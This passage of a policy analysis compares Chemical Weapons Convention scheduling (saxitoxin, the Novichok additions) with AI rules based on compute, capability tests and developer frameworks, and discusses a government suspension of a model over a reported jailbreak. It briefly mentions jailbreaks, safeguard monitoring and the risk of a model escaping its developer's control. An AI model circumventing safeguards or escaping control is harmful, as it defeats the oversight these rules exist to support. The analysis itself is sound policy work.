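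The 30-day notice for Schedule 1 transfers originally applied to every shipment of saxitoxin. OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) reports that, as a result, deliveries that had once taken days could take six to eight weeks. More than 30 countries were monitoring shellfish for the toxin, and nobody could predict when toxic plankton blooms would occur, so a laboratory that ran short of saxitoxin for its tests might be unable to check a contaminated harvest in time. Seafood exporters also depended on the tests to certify their products. Yet one supplier shipped units of only 360 micrograms, and the report put the amounts needed for monitoring far below a single lethal dose.

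Thirteen scientists at the seminar signed a statement that the notice period put lives at risk. They said transfers of less than five milligrams would meet urgent research and health needs. The governments responded by adding a paragraph to the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex that lets states send up to five milligrams of saxitoxin for "medical/diagnostic purposes" if they notify the OPCW by the time of the transfer. The change took effect on 31 October 1999, about 13 months after the seminar, according to the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000).

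Five milligrams would cover 13 of that supplier's units. But the exception is narrower than the scientists' request because it does not mention research. A laboratory that uses saxitoxin to study nerve cells would apparently still have to wait 30 days.

The other Schedule 1 rules still apply to saxitoxin. Moving it to Schedule 2 would also have ended the delay, but it would have removed the limits on production and purpose. There was little reason under the guidelines for such a move, since the lawful use was valuable but very small. Changing the one rule that caused the delay was more sensible.

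### The additions after Salisbury

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned people in Salisbury, England. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June led to a death. The agent was one of the Novichoks, a group first developed in the Soviet Union, and it was not on any of the Convention's schedules. The general purpose criterion already made the attack unlawful, but listing the agent in Schedule 1 could add production limits, declaration requirements and transfer rules.

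The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) reprints the two decisions that followed. The table lists their dates and the date of entry into force.

| Date | Event | Days since Salisbury |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose two families of chemicals | 226 |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia submits its own proposals | 270 |
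| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the joint proposal | 316 |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council examines Russia's proposals | 358 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts the joint proposal and a modified Russian one | 633 |
| 7 June 2020 | Both changes take effect | 826 |

The additions took about two years and three months. The Council made its recommendation on the joint proposal on the last day allowed, and a State Party not named in the decision then objected. If no state had objected, the joint proposal could have taken effect in about October 2019, eight months earlier.

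A state also objected to the outcome of the Council's meeting on Russia's proposals. The decision records a recommendation to adopt the joint proposal, but none to adopt Russia's. Russia then consulted the three other governments, with OPCW staff taking part, and submitted a modified version of its proposals that took account of the Director-General's evaluation. The delay at least gave the four governments time to settle what both sets of additions would contain.

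#### The competing proposals

The joint proposal's two families allow carbon chains of up to ten atoms at several positions in the molecule, so they include many chemicals that probably nobody has made.

The Russian proposal that the Conference adopted listed a much narrower family, along with two single compounds and two groups of carbamates, which are a different class of chemical. Judging by the formulas, the joint proposal already covered Russia's family and one of the two single compounds, so Russia's proposal added the other compound and the carbamates to the list.

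Both decisions added only toxic chemicals, not their precursors.

#### The guidelines and lawful uses

The Conference found that both proposals met "the criteria set forth in the Guidelines for Schedule 1", but it did not go through them one by one. The decision on the joint proposal mentions Salisbury and Amesbury, which would support the claim that the agent used there met the weapon-history criterion. The decision on Russia's proposal mentions no attack, so the case for the carbamates presumably rested on their toxicity or on past military work.

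Neither decision mentions lawful uses. The finding that the proposals met the criteria implies little or no such use, but the decisions include no market data. The joint proposal gives "No known CAS Number" for its examples. A chemical in regular trade would almost certainly have this standard identifier, so there was probably no market to protect.

Lawful use may have mattered more for the carbamates. The heading of one group could also describe pyridostigmine, a drug that treats a muscle-weakness disease and that some armies issue as protection against nerve agents. The formula under the heading is much narrower and excludes pyridostigmine. The drafters may have wanted to avoid restricting a useful drug, but the decision does not explain the wording.

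### Whether commercial use has moved a chemical

No chemical appears to have moved between schedules since the treaty took effect, for commercial or any other reason. The 2019 additions seem to have been the first changes to the lists themselves. BZ moved from Schedule 1 to Schedule 2 earlier, during the negotiations.

The procedure allows a chemical to be moved between schedules. The 1989 draft provided for "shifts between the lists", and Article XV covers every change to the Annex on Chemicals. The lack of such moves is more likely because few people have both a reason to propose one and the means to do so.

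If sales of thiodiglycol doubled, its makers might want it moved to Schedule 3, but a government would have to propose the change and, if another state objected, win a two-thirds vote. The guidelines give no figure for "large" that would settle the argument. If sales of a Schedule 3 chemical collapsed, its makers would have no reason to ask for stricter rules, and other governments might not notice the drop because plants report their output of these chemicals only in ranges. The commercial criterion seems to have mattered only when governments first place a chemical on a schedule.

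It is less clear whether any government proposed a change in 2025 or 2026. OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-First Meeting of the Validation Group* (2026) refers to Schedule 1 entries 13 to 16, the numbers given to the 2019 additions. It mentions no higher number, which suggests that no more entries had been added to Schedule 1 by spring 2026. But a report on laboratory data might not mention a pending proposal or a change to Schedule 2 or 3.

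### Where the time goes

The 826 days between Salisbury and entry into force divide into four periods:

- 226 days before any government made a proposal;
- 90 days for the Director-General's evaluation and the Council's recommendation;
- 317 days for the objection, the consultations and the wait for the Conference;
- 193 days between adoption and entry into force.

The longest period resulted from political disagreement, which a shorter deadline for the technical evaluation would not have prevented. Governments could more easily have saved time at the end, because the Conference could have set a period shorter than 180 days.

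Some of the work continued after the changes took effect. The Canada Treaty Series lists 5 February 2021 as the date they entered into force for Canada, although Article XV makes a change binding on all States Parties at the same time. The later date may reflect Canada's domestic procedures. Companies and officials also need to know which individual chemicals a family covers, so the OPCW publishes a guide. Its 2024 edition includes 84 newly added Schedule 1 chemicals, according to the National Authority CWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, an Indian government page. In April 2026, experts were still approving reference data that help laboratories and inspectors identify members of the new families.

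These delays probably made little difference to any state secretly making a Novichok agent, since such a state would hardly have declared the agent just because it was listed. Slow revision is a bigger problem for precursors with lawful uses, because honest companies' declarations can help inspectors notice an unusual purchase or a missing shipment.

The OPCW has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts who watch for new risks. The board meets at least once a year and reports to the conferences that review the treaty every five years (Clapham and Hotchkiss, 2025, *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change*). In its 2023 report, the board made 45 recommendations and warned that people could misuse AI to discover new chemical weapons and ways to make them. The board can advise governments to act on such a risk, but only a State Party can propose a change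 to the schedules. Entries that cover broad families of chemicals reduce the need for new proposals, but adding an agent from an unlisted family would require the whole procedure.

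## How AI rules measure danger and wide use

An AI consortium could not apply the Convention's tests directly, because a model has no lethal dose and no place in a chain of chemical reactions. But governments and AI companies already sort models by danger. Laws mostly start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, while developers rely more on tests of what a finished model can do. Some laws also consider how many users a model has or how much revenue its developer earns.

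### Training compute

A developer can estimate training compute in advance. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, then multiply the result by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doubling both figures raises the estimate to 2.4 × 10²⁵, above the threshold in the European Union's 2024 AI Act.

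The table lists that threshold and four American ones.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Similar duties, with independent audits for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
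| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | The developer had to report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10²⁶ | Exporters of unpublished models needed a licence | Withdrawn |

The EU figure comes from the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, when a package of amendments took effect. New York has a similar law, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats all three state laws as closely matched.

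Compute is useful to lawmakers because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe it as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer study. Rules based on compute can also apply before a model is finished. SB 53 covers a developer that has begun training and intends to pass the threshold. In the EU, a developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *EU Commission* (2025).

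As a measure of hazard, though, compute is more like the size of a chemical reactor than like toxicity or closeness to a weapon. Reactor size limits what a plant can make but does not identify the product.

#### Small models with dangerous uses

ESM3, a model that generates proteins, was trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still designate it, because the Act's criteria mention biological sequences as a type of input or output. However, ESM3 might not qualify as a general-purpose model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, its guidelines identify such models by two signs: training above 10²³ FLOP, and an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 meets the first but mainly generates proteins, so a designation could fail before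 anyone considered its hazard.

Developers can also get below a threshold on purpose, for example by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. SB 53 adds the compute from fine-tuning and other later changes to the original total, but its definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation. The Convention's structural test deals with a similar problem for close relatives of Schedule 1 chemicals, and an AI rule could treat models distilled from a model above the threshold the same way.

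#### A number that ages

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that training compute for leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in roughly 20 months.

The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but it cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. On those projections, a fixed threshold that singles out frontier models today will cover many ordinary products within a few years. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so the same threshold can become too high to catch every dangerous model.

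The European Commission must amend the EU threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal by Heim and Koessler to review thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would leave little time for a procedure like the Convention's.

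California's technology department must review its definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the department to consider whether developers can tell early on that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These considerations all favour compute over capability tests, but none concerns how dangerous a model is.

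Verification is weaker than the law's wording might suggest. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves, without an independent technical check. The OPCW also relies on declarations, but its inspectors can visit the plant and take samples. Cloud companies' billing records could already help check a developer's figure. Meters built into AI chips would be a more direct check, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread.

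### Capability tests

A capability test measures danger more directly. An evaluator might have a model attack a computer system in an isolated environment and record whether it gets in. To learn whether a model helps with biological weapons, evaluators can ask it technical questions or compare how well people do a related, harmless task with and without its help.

The attack test is the closer equivalent of toxicity, since it measures harm the model could do by itself. The biology test is more like a precursor test, because the model may bring someone closer to a weapon without directly hurting anyone. How close depends on the steps that remain. A model that explains a textbook reaction leaves most of the work undone, but one that solves the problem that usually stops amateurs might deserve the attention Schedule 1 gives to precursors used in the final stage.

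SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The Convention's test of whether a precursor is "important" is similar, if a precursor counts as less important when many other reactants could replace it.

#### Reading the results

AI evaluators have no test as settled as the standard rat toxicity test that experts recommended in 1982. Scholefield and colleagues point out that rewording a prompt can change a model's score considerably. Evaluators also cannot anticipate every dangerous ability or every way someone might use it. The UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

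Righetti, as summarised by Scholefield and colleagues, thinks that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is easier than helping a beginner make a weapon. He suggests designing tests by working backwards from evidence that would persuade a government to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could do the work with a model's help.

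His first claim holds only if the evaluators elicited the model's best performance. A user with better prompts or tools may succeed where the evaluators did not, so a model's failure on a test is weaker evidence that it is safe than a rat's survival is that a chemical has low toxicity.

Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that it is safe. The Convention uses both defaults. A chemical stays off the schedules until governments list it, but under the general purpose criterion anyone who holds it needs a permitted purpose. The choice of default matters a great deal in AI because the tests are too immature to prove much in either direction, so whoever has to provide the proof will often be unable to.

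#### Danger relative to what?

The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025). This definition compares models with one another and sets no threshold of harm. If every leading model were harmless, the best of them would still qualify. A model could also stop meeting the definition because newer models surpassed it, without becoming any safer, although the presumption based on compute would still apply to it.

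SB 53 describes the harm itself. A catastrophic risk is one in which a model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
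- a model that escapes the control of its developer or user.

A definition like this is closer to the Convention's concept of risk, and it would not change each time a company released a better model. But it only determines what large developers must assess, and which models the law covers still depends on the compute threshold.

Neither law has a proper equivalent of the weapon-history test. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, but a report does not move the model into a stricter class. That seems a missed opportunity, since a record of serious harm is better evidence than most tests provide.

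### Developers' own thresholds

Several leading companies have written policies that tie test results to safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Models at the High level require safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also require them during development.

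OpenAI applied its Critical cyber level for the first time in September 2026, to GPT-6 Astra (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It still released the model, with restrictions on advanced cyber requests. Unlike a Schedule 1 listing, the top level of OpenAI's scale therefore does not rule out ordinary commerce.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known types of weapon for people with only a basic technical background. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do much greater damage. Both resemble the Convention's tests for precursors, because they depend on who receives the help and what that person could then make. An expert team may gain little from a model that would greatly improve a beginner's chances of making a weapon.

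The wording of the levels is about as open to interpretation as the Convention's "would", "could" and "might". In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Both statements can be true, but another evaluator might have decided differently on the same evidence.

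SB 53 gives these private levels a legal role. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that defines its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The developer, not the state, sets the thresholds and can change them, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A chemical company, by contrast, cannot even propose a change to the Convention's schedules.

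Letting developers decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold makes some sense, because they know their models best and the science is changing quickly. But they have a financial interest in the answer. Companies can also define their levels differently, so a model at one company's top level may be no more dangerous than a model below another company's top level.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors to check their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors should catch a company that ignores its framework, but they will be less effective when a company follows a lenient one.

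### Users as a reason for stricter rules

The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their providers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, considering the criteria in Annex XIII.

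The Annex has seven criteria, and like the Convention's guidelines it gives them no weights:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on capability tests, along with the model's autonomy and access to tools;
- impact on the EU market due to the model's reach;
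- the number of registered end users.

The only figure in the list concerns reach, with the Act presuming a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on legal responsibility for AI harms, argues that apart from the counts of business users and parameters, it is unclear what would lead the European Commission to designate a model. The Commission has since given one indication, writing in guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

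#### Whether reach is enough

Passing 10,000 business users creates a presumption about one criterion, but the Commission must still decide whether the model poses a systemic risk.

Lawyers could disagree about whether the Commission may designate a model for its reach alone. The text refers to "capabilities or an impact", which suggests that a mediocre model with enormous reach could qualify. *Position* (2025), a paper on how regulators might use techniques that make models forget data, quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk. This definition also seems to support designation for reach alone, because it lists a significant effect on the EU market due to reach separately from harm to health, safety or rights.

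But *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and show systemic risk as the Act defines it. This is the better reading because the Act's definition ties systemic risk to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A model's reach therefore probably strengthens the case for systemic risk, with some evidence of capability still needed.

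The July 2026 amendments left the main test in Article 51 in place. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). On 29 August, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security and outside testing, and that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models.

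### Revenue as a reason for stricter rules

California and Illinois use revenue, not user numbers, to decide which frontier developers have extra duties. The duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. The California figures come from the text of SB 53, and the Illinois figures come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

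Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, report serious incidents, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments in the release report, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

Revenue is a poor measure of how widely a model is used. It need not come from AI, so a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model for its warehouses would count as large. A start-up that had raised $3 billion from investors but sold nothing would not count as large, even if its model was more dangerous.

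The threshold makes more sense as a measure of what a company can afford. California's legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the yearly review must keep the definition aimed at "well-resourced" developers. Illinois presumably had a similar aim. California's legislators also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law.

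The Convention also exempts small producers from some duties, but it does so because they have less material to divert, regardless of how much their owners earn. These exemptions mostly don't apply to Schedule 1 chemicals. SB 53 has no equivalent rule that withdraws a small company's exemptions if its model is exceptionally dangerous.

### Published weights under the AI Diffusion Rule

The US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule was mainly about exports of advanced chips, but it also covered model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model. Exporters would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

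The rule did not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The department judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights were, for now, greater than the risks. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. Foreign buyers could already download a better model for free, so requiring a licence would have achieved little.

This second exemption would have moved the boundary without a vote or a new rule. Each time somebody published a stronger model, the closed models below it would have become free to export. This would have kept the control from becoming pointless, but it would also have let one company loosen the rules for all its competitors by publishing a model, however dangerous that model was.

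In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule is still the clearest example of an AI control that became less strict because of a model's benefits.

Free and open-source models can be exempt from some of the EU AI Act's ordinary duties, but those with systemic risk must still meet the additional ones, according to the *General FAQ*. SB 53 has no exemption for free and open-source models, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify.

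### Reach as exposure and reach as cost

The table compares these measures with the Convention's.

| Rule | Measure | Effect of a higher figure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, when governments choose a schedule | Lawful production across the industry | Favours a lighter schedule | Strict controls would disrupt more lawful business |
| Convention, within a schedule | Quantity at one plant | More duties | Someone could divert more of the chemical |
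| EU AI Act | Business users and end users | Favours stricter treatment | Harm could spread to more people |
| SB 53 and SB 315 | Developer's revenue | More duties above $500 million | A larger company can bear the cost |
| AI Diffusion Rule, withdrawn | Whether the weights are public | No export licence | Open models have economic and social benefits |

The EU Act and the Convention's schedules treat wide use in opposite ways because they use it to measure different things. Under the EU Act, a large number of users is a reason for more duties on a model, because it indicates how many people a fault or misuse could affect. Under the Convention, a large market is a reason for fewer duties on a chemical, mainly because it indicates how burdensome strict controls would be.

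The number of users matters most when a model fails without anyone misusing it. An invoice-checking model that makes the same mistake for every customer harms 100 businesses if it has 100 customers and 10,000 if it has 10,000, so the total harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of users.

The number of users is a reasonable guide to the damage from widespread faults, but a weak guide to the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to build a weapon. Suppose that one user in a million wants to build a weapon and that a single success would be a catastrophe. A model with 10,000 users has about a one per cent chance of having such a person among them. A model with 10 million users almost certainly has at least one. Further growth adds more potential attackers, but at least one almost certainly had access already. If a thief steals the weights, the number of legitimate customers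 hardly matters.

The consequences of classification also help explain why wide use counts towards classifying an AI model as a systemic risk but against listing a chemical in Schedule 1. The provider of a systemic-risk model must do more testing and reporting but can go on selling it. Much of the cost of this work is fixed, so it is easier to bear when a model has many customers. If the work cost €5 million a year, that would be €50,000 for each of 100 business customers but only €500 for each of 10,000. A Schedule 1 listing, by contrast, ends ordinary commerce in a chemical, so the loss grows with each additional lawful user. Regulators can therefore reasonably impose more duties on a widely used product while being more reluctant to prohibit it.

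Reserving frontier AI for a consortium would prohibit it for everyone else, so the more relevant precedent is the Convention's treatment of a large market as a sign of what a restriction would cost. This precedent is difficult to apply to new models because their reach, unlike their training compute, is unknown before release. For a model that nobody has trained yet, the closest evidence would be the market for existing models with similar abilities.

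## Whether economic value should lighten controls on AI

The Convention's negotiators seem to have kept phosgene off the strictest schedule because too many factories needed it. Similar reasoning would put a widely used AI model in a lighter tier of control than its capabilities alone would justify, and so outside the reserved frontier. The argument has three premises:

1. Restricting a widely used model is costly.
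2. States and companies will not accept a regime that imposes that cost.
3. Monitoring can contain the danger that remains.

An episode in June 2026 provides some evidence on all three. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from that model and from Mythos 5, a less restricted version. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the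 model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government then lifted the controls and access began to return on 1 July.

Anthropic came close to making the whole argument in its statement. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", warned that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry, and defended its monitoring. But its main complaint was that the evidence of danger was weak, and it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process.

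### The cost of restricting a popular model

Leading models have a large market. Anthropic published its figures in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* summarises. It added figures for a third quarter in an amended filing, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* covers.

OpenAI is still private and publishes less. An unnamed person told Bloomberg its quarterly revenue, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives its annualized revenue, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives the number of paying customers that OpenAI reported to investors.

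| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue in 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts in a prospectus, which need an audit |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | Part-year accounts, probably unaudited |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Part-year accounts, probably unaudited |
| Anthropic's customers worth at least $100,000 a year | More than 11,900 | Company's own count |
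| OpenAI's revenue, July to September 2026 | About $10 billion | Unaudited, from an unnamed source |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Unaudited, recent sales projected over a year |
| ChatGPT's paying customers | About 100 million | Company's own count |

Those paying customers are 8.5 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, which implies about 1.2 billion weekly users. Most users pay nothing, so revenue doesn't measure what the service is worth to them. More than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over 12 months.

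Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are hard to compare. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that a figure for OpenAI's recurring revenue fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. A consortium that measured economic value by revenue would first need its own accounting rules.

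#### Total value and added value

These totals overstate what a restriction would cost, because customers who lose one model can usually switch to another. They lose only the difference in value between the restricted model and the best one they may still use, plus the expense of switching. Suppose an engineering firm saves $100,000 a month with a restricted model and could save $90,000 with a permitted one. The restriction costs the firm $10,000 a month, a tenth of its savings, plus a one-off sum for changing its software.

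Companies have little reason to publish the smaller number. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic effectively put its market opportunity at $40 trillion by estimating the value of the work the world's "knowledge workers" did in 2025. People did that work, much of it without AI, so the figure does not measure how much better one Claude model is than another.

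During the June suspension, Anthropic's customers could still use an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so they lost only the difference between that model and Fable 5. The rise in Anthropic's revenue from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third is weak evidence that this difference was small, because customers had barely begun to use Fable 5. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter, also points out that nobody can isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension using two company-wide sales figures taken two and a half months apart.

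There is also evidence that large customers can switch AI suppliers within months. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since its dispute with the company over military use of Claude.

However, the department could move to Anthropic's rivals, while a consortium's boundary would apply to those rivals too. Customers would have to drop to the best model below the boundary, whoever made it. The June suspension and the department's move therefore understate the cost of a general restriction. The first premise is true, but nobody has published the figure that would show how large the cost is.

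#### Costs that revenue leaves out

A fair comparison also has to count the harm a model might do, which the price customers pay may not cover. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also warned that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure (International Business Times, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). People who had never used the model would bear much of that loss.

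Suppose, with invented figures, that restricting a class of models would cost $20 billion a year in added value, and that the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $10 trillion. Judged on average losses alone, the restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by more than one in 500. Capability tests are far too rough to distinguish a chance of one in 200 from one in 2,000, so even perfect economic data would not settle whether the restriction is worthwhile.

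### Whether states and companies would refuse

The second premise is a prediction, and the June episode is evidence against a strong version of it. The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and the company announced the same day that it was withdrawing its flagship product, though it disagreed with the order.

That does not show that many governments would accept a permanent boundary. This government lifted its controls in less than three weeks, and it was acting on its own authority against a company it was already in dispute with. In a consortium, a government would have to accept a limit that other states had helped to set, and keep it when a domestic company complained.

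Investors seem able to tolerate the risk of a ban. After the suspension, the forecasting company FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares by 21 May 2027 from about 88 per cent to about 78 per cent. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and customers, as Business Standard reports in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It still went ahead with the sale, offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November.

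Companies may be more willing to accept a limit that also binds their rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow its development alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. If that is right, companies resist controls partly because they fear falling behind, and a well-enforced international boundary could reduce that fear.

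But a lighter tier for today's popular models would not settle the companies' main objection. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models. By the end of September it had committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it to compute and infrastructure. Even if the boundary left every existing product alone, Anthropic could find some of that capacity hard to pay for, because it is counting on growth. Companies would therefore probably object most to limits on future models, whose commercial use nobody can measure yet.

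Even if states would refuse strict controls, their refusal would not make the models any safer. The Convention lightened some controls to keep inspections workable and retain industry's support. A consortium might have to do the same, but it should record when it lightens a control to win agreement, so that members don't later mistake the decision for a finding of low risk.

### Whether monitoring can contain the danger

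Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 is a good account of what monitoring can do. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others worked with the company and spent thousands of hours in total trying to get round the safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic aimed to limit what narrow jailbreaks could unlock, make universal ones very hard to find, and detect and shut down any attack that succeeded.

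Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days and said this carried "real costs" with customers. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter. Closer monitoring therefore makes a model less attractive and lowers the commercial value that the monitoring is supposed to protect.

Anthropic said it suspected that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it thought someone would likely find a universal jailbreak eventually. It claimed that the safeguards reduced Fable 5's risks to about the level of models already on sale. That may be right, but it is Anthropic's own assessment.

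#### A model can gain abilities

Phosgene is as toxic now as it was in 1915, so if governments judged it correctly once, they do not have to test it again. But an AI model can become more capable after its release, because its developer can train it further and users can connect it to tools. A model that only answers questions may be fairly safe, but it could be much more dangerous if it can run programs and work for several days. A classification should therefore cover a particular version with particular tools, and lapse when either changes.

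AI also changes faster than chemistry. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe that the Convention's 1997 inspection protocols largely still work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed, whereas AI capabilities evolve in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Changes to the Convention's schedules can take longer than these cycles. Adding the Novichok agents to Schedule 1 took more than 24 months, and even an uncontested change can take about 12.

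*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping a compute limit current by having regulators adjust it when a new model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This is sensible, but a limit that keeps falling will eventually reach the compute used for models already on sale. An exemption for popular models would then protect the models the lower limit was meant to cover.

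#### Copies and published weights

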